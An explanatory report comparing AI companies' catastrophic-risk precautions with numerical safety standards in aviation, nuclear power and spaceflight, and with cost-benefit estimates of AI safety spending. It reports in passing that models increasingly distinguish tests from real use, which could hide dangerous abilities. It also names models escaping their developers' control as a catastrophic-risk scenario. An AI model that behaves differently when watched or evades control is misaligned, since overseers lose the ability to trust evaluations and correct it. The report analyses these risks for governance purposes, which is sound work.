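# Do the precautions taken against high-stakes technological risks match the size of the risks?

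## What it means for precautions to fall short

Some technologies can do enormous harm when they break down or somebody misuses them. A nuclear reactor can contaminate a region, an airliner can kill everyone on board, and a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses can start an epidemic. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest of these technologies and the most disputed, since on some accounts it could kill everyone. The people who run these technologies all take precautions, such as containment buildings, backup systems, and rules about who may handle what. Safety engineers have long asked whether precautions are as strong as the risks require, but the question is fairly new in AI. It is difficult to answer partly because people use the word "require" in several senses.

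### Hazard, risk and tolerance

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Water on a staircase is an example from *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote for its staff. A risk consists of the probability that a hazard causes harm and the severity of that harm. HSE puts a British worker's risk of a fatal accident at work at less than 1 in 100,000 a year. That statement would be of little use if it omitted the number or the word "fatal".

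Engineers often multiply the probability of an accident by the harm it would cause to get an expected harm. If an accident that would kill 100 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year. A factory where one worker dies every ten years has the same expected harm, though many people would regard the first risk as worse. HSE accepts that its staff may need to consider how the public feel about a high hazard as well as its expected harm.

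Precautions lower the probability of harm, its severity or both. The residual risk is the risk that remains after precautions are taken, and HSE says it never reaches zero unless the activity stops. The risk tolerance is the highest residual risk that a regulator, a company or a society says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. A safety shortfall is the amount by which the residual risk exceeds the tolerance.

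Calculations of risk can be wrong, so careful engineers add a safety margin by aiming for a calculated risk well below the level they tolerate. If the tolerance is one accident in 10,000 years and the engineers suspect their estimate could be off by a factor of ten, they should design for a calculated risk of one accident in 100,000 years.

### What a risk "requires"

In the plainest sense, precautions fall short when they don't meet the requirements of the law or a regulator. Some regulators set numerical limits, while British health and safety law mostly requires employers to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

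Economists tend instead to say that precautions fall short when a further measure would cost less than the harm it would prevent. British law makes a similar comparison but gives more weight to safety. Under a test that the Court of Appeal laid down in 1949, an employer must adopt a measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), no employer has to spend £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. HSE acknowledges that there is no simple formula for cases between these extremes.

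Precautions can also fall short of what the developer or operator has promised. The promised level may be stricter than the law requires or laxer than is sensible, and it matters because other people may have relied on it.

One precaution can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a chemical plant stores a toxic gas near a town (every figure here is invented). A major leak would kill 100 people. With no special precautions, the chance of such a leak is 1 in 1,000 a year. The owner installs a containment system that cuts it to 1 in 20,000. The regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000, but the owner has promised the town 1 in 100,000. A second containment system would cut the chance to 1 in 200,000 and cost £50,000 a year.

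The economic test compares the second system's cost with its benefit. The system would lower the yearly chance of a leak by 0.000045, which with 100 potential victims would save an average of 0.0045 lives a year. If society values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £9,000 a year. This is far below the £50,000 cost, so under a plain comparison the owner should stop at one system. Under a rule tilted towards safety, the owner must buy the second system unless it costs more than ten times its benefit. The owner would then have to buy it, because £50,000 is less than £90,000.

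| Test | What it demands | Is the first system enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's limit | At most 1 leak in 10,000 years | Yes, by a factor of two |
| Plain cost-benefit comparison | Further measures only if benefit exceeds cost | Yes |
| Cost-benefit comparison tilted tenfold towards safety | Further measures unless cost exceeds ten times the benefit | No |
| Owner's promise | At most 1 leak in 100,000 years | No, by a factor of five |

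If the leak would kill 10,000 people instead of 100, the second system's benefit rises to £900,000 a year, and the system is justified even under the plain comparison. But the plant still complies with the regulator's limit, because that limit restricts only probability.

For AI, breaking the law and breaking a company's own promise partly overlap. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must cover certain subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the company decides where to set those thresholds. The company may also change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Similarly, companies that follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act,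 set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them.

Much therefore depends on what the companies promise, and their promises have tended to be vague. In 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* committed the company not to deploy models with highly dangerous abilities until the risks were "sufficiently minimized", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* referred to keeping risks "below acceptable levels", but neither phrase puts a number on the risk allowed.

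Companies can also change their promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 the company substantially rewrote the policy. Rewriting a policy does not necessarily weaken it, and HSE does not object to a firm relaxing a self-imposed standard as long as it still meets the legal one. But where the law sets no minimum, a company could close a shortfall on paper by changing its promise.

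### How precautions fall short

Sometimes the standard itself is too lax, as with the plant that might kill 10,000 people and is still within its limit. A subtler problem can arise when a product is judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a baseline such as the products already on the market. Many AI developers judge new models this way. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the companies choose different baselines, and that the baselines shift. If each model is only slightly riskier than its competitors and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, the total risk can rise substantially without any company breaking its own rule.

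In other cases the standard is sound but the precautions don't meet it. For example, a valve in a containment system may stick, or a filter meant to block requests about weapons may let a reworded request through. The obvious remedy is usually to repair the precaution or add another, though this can be expensive.

Precautions also fall short, in a different way, when nobody can show whether they meet the standard. Suppose the plant's estimate of 1 in 20,000 could be off by a factor of ten. The true figure might then be 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. Ten years without a leak would give inspectors almost no evidence about which figure is right, because a plant would have a 99.5% chance of such a record at the worse figure and a 99.95% chance at the better one.

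This plant may be perfectly safe even though its safety is unproven. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI, states that an inability to measure a system's risks does not imply that they are high or low. It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume a system is safe because a team searched for flaws and found none. The search may have been poor. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or money.

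Precautions also fall short, in a sense, when their adequacy is unproven, because people near a plant then bear a risk of unknown size. In Britain, an operator who rejects a further safety measure must show that it would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects a more rigorous argument when the initial risk is larger. An operator who cannot prove that a plant is safe needs better evidence or a safety margin wide enough to cover the uncertainty, and adding more equipment of the same kind may provide neither.

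It is hardest to judge whether precautions fall short when a technology is new. For most workplaces, HSE inspectors can compare an employer's measures with recognised good practice that regulators, employers and unions have agreed over years of discussion. A new technology may have no established good practice and no accident record. Tests of AI models before release mostly measure what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues stress that this is not the same as the probability or severity of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Several companies could not tell from their tests whether models they released in 2025 would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, so they added extra safeguards as a precaution.

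A vague standard, much like a vague measurement, makes it hard to tell whether precautions are enough. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's safety framework uses "appropriate" and "acceptable" risk as discretionary terms and has no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Without definite criteria, even a perfect measurement of the remaining risk would not settle whether that company's precautions were enough. Bengio and colleagues also know of no established way for outsiders to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

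### Too much precaution

Precautions can also exceed what a risk requires. The £1 million spent on preventing bruised knees cannot be spent on preventing the explosion. NIST warns that trying to eliminate every risk can be counterproductive because it uses up scarce resources and makes it harder to deal with the worst risks first. HSE tells its inspectors to accept weaker controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is much less dangerous than people had thought.

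Excessive precautions with AI often prevent beneficial uses of a model. A system that refuses every question about viruses will refuse vaccine researchers too, so the European Commission's code encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value to medicine. A false negative (judging something safe when it is dangerous) can do far more harm than a false positive, the opposite error, which is a reason to accept many false positives, though not an unlimited number.

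### Catastrophic risk from AI, and the precautions against it

When AI companies write about catastrophic risk, they mostly mean that someone uses a model to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, that a model carries out or assists large cyberattacks, or that a model escapes the control of the people responsible for it. California's law defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with such weapons, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. Help does not count if it consists of information already publicly available in much the same form. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses this definition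 together with the EU's. The scenarios that worry some researchers most, in which nobody survives, are far worse than an incident that kills 50 people, and a precaution adequate for such an incident may be nowhere near adequate for them.

Before an AI model exists, developers can filter hazardous material out of its training data. They can then train it to refuse dangerous requests. Once the model is in use, software can monitor what people type and what the model produces. Companies may reserve risky functions for users whose identity they have verified, or release a model to a small group first. They also guard its weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who had them could run the model without the company's monitoring. Some of the most useful controls are outside the model, such as checks on who can buy the materials for a biological weapon. No layer is reliable alone,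 but the hope is that an attacker who gets through one will be stopped by another.

Companies set out when they will apply these measures in a frontier safety framework, a document that says how they will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that are supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model can help a novice build a weapon, the company tightens security and monitoring, or holds the model back. A threshold is an imperfect substitute for a risk tolerance because it doesn't directly account for how many people would try to misuse the model or how well the safeguards would stop them. Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies often apply thresholds without a safety margin. Under the European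 code, companies should include a margin that allows for abilities the tests failed to draw out, improvements after the tests, and users getting around the safeguards.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Numerical safety standards show how much risk other industries have agreed to accept, which gives a point of comparison for AI. Cost-benefit estimates are used to judge whether a given level of safety is worth its price, and they depend heavily on the probabilities that go into them. Accident records can show whether engineers' predictions came true, including predictions from probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure probabilities of a system's parts along each path to an accident. There is no such record for an accident that has never happened, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, so reviewers have to judge whether the argument for safety is strong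 enough to rely on.

Accident investigations can establish why precautions failed in a particular case and whether anyone had seen the failure coming. Direct tests, in which people try to defeat an AI system's safeguards, give evidence of whether those safeguards currently work. Gradings of company plans can reveal a vague or missing standard, but not a broken filter. Insiders may know about both kinds of flaw, though outsiders often can't check what they say. In economic models, a developer may spend too little on safety because much of the harm would be an externality, falling on people who had no part in the decision. All this evidence will sometimes run out before a decision is due, which raises a question of principle about when to treat a system as dangerous until someone shows that it is safe.

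## Numerical safety standards in other industries and in AI

Aviation, nuclear power and human spaceflight all quantify the residual risk they accept. The figures range from 1 in a billion to 1 in 270, mostly because they measure different things. AI companies have published almost nothing comparable.

### Where the numbers come from

In US aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The figure is so small because it applies to each kind of failure separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective is that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that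 could each cause a fatal accident, a round number chosen for the calculation, each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per hour.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), exempts some cabin safety equipment from the numerical standard because evacuations vary too much to determine the probability of a failure. The FAA instead asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

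Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. These figures are judgements about how much risk people should have to bear. The upper one is at least ten times a British worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident at work. American regulators apply the same two numbers to reactor accidents instead of a person's risk of death. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, gives the US limits as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the core and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity.

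NASA's limit is far looser. Its contracts with Boeing and SpaceX allowed at most a 1 in 270 chance of "loss of crew", meaning that at least one person on board dies or is permanently disabled during a mission. *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*, a Space.com article, gives the space shuttle's figure as 1 in 90. The 1 in 270 limit covers a 210-day stay at the International Space Station. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* reports a separate limit of 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry, which leaves roughly 1 in 590 for the months in orbit. NASA's safety panel doubted that either company would meet the requirement, and the first astronauts to fly SpaceX's capsule told SpaceNews that no single number could express the risk they were accepting.

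### The region between two limits

A nuclear plant that exposes its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year falls between the two British limits. It may operate only if its owner has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Meeting that condition is not enough if the risk is above the upper limit, and the owner normally needs no further measures if the risk is below the lower one.

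Setting two limits gives operators a reason to keep reducing risk after they meet the first, which a single limit does not. Koessler and colleagues report that critics find the region between the limits vague and blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation. Supervising operators in that region also takes a lot of work. According to Behrens and Özcan, British inspectors judge each plant's safety case individually, and numerical limits play a smaller part than in the United States.

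Government agencies decide how much risk is acceptable in all four industries that Behrens and Özcan studied (nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals), and companies have to show that they meet the standard. Behrens and Özcan found that AI developers, by contrast, mostly governed themselves.

### What AI companies use instead

Most AI developers define capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, for example, covers a model that can automate entire operations "against reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which sounds more like a risk tolerance but leaves "severe" undefined. Magic, a small AI company, has one of the more definite thresholds. It applies if a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new software vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure.

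None of these thresholds includes a probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold can therefore be too lax, or too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has strengthened its defences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave every company a score below 25% on whether it stated a risk tolerance that outsiders could verify.

The thresholds also differ enough that similar models can get different treatment. In April 2026, testers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. As Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's policy no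 longer had a cyber threshold, so the stronger result triggered no requirements under it. Anthropic may still have taken precautions with Mythos Preview.

### How marginal risk adds up

Some companies also judge a model by its marginal risk. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy it. Other developers compare a model with human performance, their own previous model or an earlier state of the world. OpenAI's baseline for biological weapons is the set of tools available in 2021.

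*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the sound argument that a model whose weights anyone can download adds very little risk if it provides only what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Blocking such a model would hurt its users somewhat and barely hinder an attacker.

The trouble comes when companies apply this reasoning repeatedly. Suppose two companies make eight releases a year between them, and each may release a model that adds up to 10% to the risk from the most dangerous model already available. At the start, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. (These figures are invented.)

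| Release | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Increase over previous model | Increase over starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 9,091 | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 1 in 8,264 | 10% | 21% |
| 8th (after one year) | 1 in 4,665 | 10% | 114% |
| 16th (after two years) | 1 in 2,176 | 10% | 359% |
| 24th (after three years) | 1 in 1,015 | 10% | 885% |

Every release passes, but the risk grows almost tenfold in three years. If the companies had measured each model against the starting point, the second release would have failed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth and calls it "a slippery slope", although it sees some value in comparing new models with existing ones.

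According to Ziosi and colleagues, European transport regulators require that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This comparative rule keeps the risk per system from gradually rising.

A fixed baseline is harder to defend when a rival's model is already on sale, because a company that holds back a similar model may prevent very little harm. One option is to keep the marginal comparison and add a ceiling on total risk, but somebody would have to decide how much total risk is tolerable, and no single company can enforce that limit on the others. Some risks also lack a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases its misuse estimates on how much harm would occur without language models, and notes that no such baseline exists for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI.

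### Deriving thresholds from expected harm

Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk it tolerates, then estimate how capable a model would have to be to exceed that risk, and set its capability thresholds at that level. Everyday decisions would still depend mainly on capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk.

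Anterola and colleagues tried to do this in a way that would set a common minimum for all companies. For cyberattacks, they calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide that total among ten kinds of attack.

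One of the ten is ransomware against large organisations, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of damage per success. They further assume that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, and they take the success rate of those attempts from its 6 out of 10 in the simulated attack:

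5,000 extra attempts × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

The same calculation for all ten kinds gives $67.9 billion of harm a year. They compare this with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from the property-damage figure in California's law. To bring the harm below that benchmark, a company's safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what it would be if the model were open to the public. They estimate that the harm would fall to $0.32 billion if the model were limited to vetted customers, and double to $135.8 billion if its weights were published.

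Anterola and colleagues rightly call these numbers illustrative. Most of the inputs are their own guesses, including all the figures for how well vetting works. The $1 billion in California's law refers to a single incident, whereas their total consists largely of small crimes spread over a year. They also leave out any help that AI gives defenders. Their second estimate of the ransomware success rate, built up from the separate stages of an attack, is 8.4%. Using it instead of 60% would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

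According to the paper's appendix, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion in harm a year, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crime. If that is right, much weaker models available to the public were already about fifty times over the benchmark of $1 billion a year. Either society has been tolerating far more harm than that, or the estimate is much too high. In both cases, the dollar figure does little to show how capable a model must be before safeguards should tighten.

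They don't base their proposed threshold on it. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once testers could show that it completes the full simulated attack within a fixed computing budget at a rate above zero. No model released before 2026 had done so. The threshold is clear and outsiders can check it, but it is another capability threshold, only loosely linked to a tolerated level of harm.

They propose no working threshold for biological weapons, because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. For the automation of AI research, they propose to act when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. On a composite index of test scores, they calculate that Anthropic's models up to Mythos Preview had improved about 2.7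 times faster than trend. They chose the fivefold threshold because it fits commitments that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already made. Those commitments make the threshold easier to agree on, but they are not evidence that progress at four times the trend would be safe.

### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating cyber risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that feed into it. The paper applies the idea to phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money.

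A toy version with invented numbers shows how this could support a threshold. Suppose criminals write 40% of phishing messages with a capable AI model, and these messages fool 6% of recipients, while other phishing messages fool 2%. Overall, phishing succeeds 3.6% of the time (0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 2%). If the tolerated rate is 3%, the risk is too high. Safeguards that cut the AI-written share to 10% would lower the success rate to 2.4%. If a later experiment finds that AI-written messages fool 10% of recipients instead of 6%, analysts can change that one number, and the success rate with safeguards rises to 2.8%.

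Real networks have many more variables. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses them to compare scenarios such as ransomware and data theft with and without AI. The method can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and it shows which assumption produced which result. But it can't correct a bad guess, and experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities for a large network. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a specific limit.

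### A stated chance of catastrophe against the nuclear limit

Some AI executives have estimated the danger themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be between 10 and 25 percent. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from If Anyone Builds It, a site that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, compares this estimate with NASA's limit of 1 in 270 on the risk to astronauts. Taken at face value, Amodei's range is 27 to 68 times NASA's limit, and astronauts volunteer to take their risk.

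The British nuclear limit makes a better comparison because it protects the public, but it is a yearly risk of death for one person. Converting Amodei's estimate into those units takes two assumptions that he did not supply. One is the period over which the catastrophe might happen. A 10% chance spread evenly over 50 years is about 0.21% a year, and a 25% chance over 20 years is about 1.4% a year. The other is the share of people who would die. Multiplying the two gives an average person's yearly risk:

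| Share of people killed | 10% chance over 50 years | 25% chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 in 475 (21 times the limit) | 1 in 70 (143 times) |
| One in ten | 1 in 4,750 (2.1 times) | 1 in 700 (14 times) |
| One in a hundred | 1 in 47,500 (within the limit) | 1 in 7,000 (1.4 times) |

On most of these readings, the risk exceeds the level that Britain's nuclear regulator treats as unacceptable, and on the worst reading it is far above that level. If the lower estimate is correct and the catastrophe would kill one person in a hundred, the risk falls in the middle region, where a nuclear operator would still have to take every reasonably practicable precaution.

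The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of unit. A 10% chance over 50 years is about 2.4 in 10 million per hour. That is 240 times aviation's limit for a single failure condition but only 2.4 times the objective for all of an aircraft's systems combined. The second comparison is fairer because Amodei's estimate isn't confined to one kind of failure. Even so, everyone would be exposed to the risk of an AI catastrophe all the time, whereas passengers risk a crash only while they fly.

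Amodei's range is also a personal judgement, not the output of a risk assessment. Inspectors can examine the model behind a nuclear operator's estimate, whereas outsiders can only agree or disagree with Amodei's. *If Anyone Builds It* calls his range "ridiculously optimistic", and many other people think it is much too high.

His estimate seems to cover AI as a whole, while the nuclear limit applies to one plant. If five companies contributed equally to the risk, the 21-fold excess in the table would be about fourfold for each. A company might use the marginal-risk argument to claim that its own share is smaller still, because its rivals would carry on without it. If every company relies on that argument, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

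AI's benefits might also be large enough to justify more risk than a power station's do, for instance if AI cures diseases that kill millions of people a year. Koessler and colleagues think benefits should influence the limit. But they are a stronger reason to set a different limit than to have no limit. Nuclear power has benefits too, and a British operator can't use them to justify a risk above 1 in 10,000. One argument for a stricter limit is that limits on individual risk don't account for the possibility of everyone dying at once.

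The comparison therefore can't establish how far AI companies' precautions fall short. But if Amodei's estimate is right and the catastrophe would kill a large part of humanity, the risk exceeds the limits other industries observe.

### Can AI adopt such standards?

One objection is that numerical safety standards in other industries depend on knowing how things fail. Probabilistic risk assessment was first used on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method works when engineers can specify the failures in advance. A language model does open-ended work, its reasoning is opaque, and its mistakes can look like correct answers.

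In response, some researchers have adapted the method. Assessors systematically review a system's abilities, knowledge and access to the world, trace the paths from each to possible harms, and then work backwards from the harms. They report bands of risk and state their assumptions. The workshop paper calls this approach robust and defensible, although one of the approach's inventors co-wrote the paper. The approach should catch hazards that a list of familiar scenarios would miss, but nobody can be sure that it catches them all.

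The lack of accident statistics is a harder problem. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, like aviation's one in a billion, but concedes that uses such as emergency response have no accident record to derive a rate from. A society can decide what risk it will tolerate without accident records, but it needs them, or some substitute, to check whether a system meets the limit. Testing alone probably couldn't demonstrate very low failure rates. Aviation offers a precedent for this too, since the FAA prescribes design features when it can't determine a probability.

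Ziosi and colleagues also caution that a numerical score can give false precision by hiding uncertainty, especially when people use it to compare very different risks. Koessler and colleagues say that a strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Companies could do this easily, since replacing one defensible success rate with another changed the ransomware figure in the cyber calculation sevenfold.

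For this reason Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions for now, not to settle them. They still see a use for a limit fixed in advance, because it makes it harder for a company to discover a risk and then decide that it is acceptable. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the number down. Critics can dispute a written number, such as the 60% in the ransomware estimate, more easily than a promise that risks will be "sufficiently minimized".

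## Estimates of how much safety is worth paying for

A regulator who sets a limit on risk decides how safe a plant must be, while a cost-benefit analyst asks whether the next safety measure is worth its price. Answering that question requires putting a money value on preventing a death.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in an accident this year, and each would pay $100 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose death the money will prevent, and it is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. Economists estimate it mostly from people's choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay they require to take a dangerous job. US agencies use a value of about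 $10 million or more when they evaluate safety rules.

Multiplying such a figure by the number of deaths a measure would prevent gives the most worth paying for it, as with the chemical plant's second containment system.

### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the same arithmetic to the chance that AI kills everyone. If that chance is 1%, removing it is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 20 years, the country could spend $5,000 per person a year over that period, which Jones rounds to 5% of GDP.

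Jones considers 1% conservative. In a survey he cites, the median estimate among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. He also counts only people alive now, so the result doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

Jones compares the sum with what Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid it. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if the risk from AI is at least as large. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. An earlier calculation he made with two colleagues implied that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. Another weakness of the comparison is that people knew staying at home would lower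 their risk of infection, whereas nobody knows how much safety a given sum buys in AI.

### A model of the best budget

No amount of money could remove the whole risk for certain. Jones therefore built a model in which people divide their income between consumption and lowering the risk. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period of several years, and either kills everybody or passes. The risk that remains depends on how much people have spent:

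remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αs)]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever eliminate, and s is the share of GDP spent on safety each year. The parameter α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Because of the exponential, each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Jones derives α from a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a full year's GDP on removing it. If the dangerous period lasts T years, α = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

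| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that money can eliminate (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Length of the dangerous period (T) | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |

People should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do them more good as consumption. At that point, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers: the effectiveness of spending, the remaining risk, and the value of a life measured in years of consumption. For a rough answer, Jones takes the remaining risk to be 1% and assumes that 1% more spending lowers it by at least 0.01% of its level, which gives an effectiveness of 0.01. A life valued at $10 million is worth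 about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Safety should therefore get nearly 2% of GDP (0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%). In slides for a meeting in July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8% with a risk of 0.1% and an effectiveness of 0.1.

Whether to spend anything at all depends on what the first dollar buys. Let W be the value of eliminating all the removable risk, as a multiple of one year's GDP. An average American has about 40 years to live and would have about 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. With a 1% risk, half of it removable, W is 120 × 1% × 0.5 = 0.6. Spending is worthwhile if, approximately,

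ξ × T × W > 1.

At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If money could eliminate only a fifth as much of the risk, or were only a fifth as effective, the left side would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

In the full solution, the optimal spending at the baseline is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time. Halving either the risk or the value of life lowers the optimal spending to 8.3% of GDP. The lowest result, 5.9%, comes from assuming that money can eliminate only a fifth of the risk, and the highest, 29.5%, from giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population.

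Jones ran 10 million simulations to allow for uncertainty in all his assumptions at once, drawing a value for each at random from its range. He repeated the simulations with some concern for future people and with a wider range of risks.

| | Only people alive now | One future generation counts too | Risk between 0 and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations where the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
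| Simulations where it is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The simulations in which the best budget is zero combine low risk with ineffective spending. Each simulation finds the best budget for people who know the risk and how well spending works, but a real government must choose one budget without knowing either. The zeros therefore don't mean there is a one-in-three chance that the government should spend nothing. Some spending can still be a good bet even if it would be wasted in some cases, because it would prevent a catastrophe in others. For the same reason, the 8.1% average isn't the best budget for an uncertain government.

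### Which assumptions matter most

The size of the risk matters much more than the value of life, particularly when the risk is below 1%. Even a value of $5 million per life justifies a very large budget. Solving Jones's equation with a risk of 0.3%, his figure for Covid, and everything else at the baseline gives a best budget of about 2.7% of GDP. Below a risk of about 0.24%, the best budget is zero. His simulations give such low risks little weight. Because he treats every value from 0 to 2% as equally likely, only one simulation in twenty has a risk below 0.1%. Someone who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at one in a thousand would reject that range, and therefore Jones's conclusion.

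The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption about how well mitigation works. Jones calls the calculation "incomplete so far" in the slides because it leaves this question open. The 50% baseline is a round number not based on measurement. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that more computing power for safety research could cut a 25% chance of catastrophe to 14%, but that result also depends on an assumed relationship between research and safety.

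The next table shows how the best budget changes with effectiveness when the other assumptions stay at the baseline. The middle three results are Jones's, and the others follow from his equations.

| How well spending works | Best yearly budget |
|---|---|
| A whole year's GDP eliminates 10% of the removable risk | Zero |
| A whole year's GDP eliminates 20% | 7.2% of GDP |
| A whole year's GDP eliminates 50% | 15.8% of GDP |
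| A whole year's GDP eliminates 80% | 12.5% of GDP |
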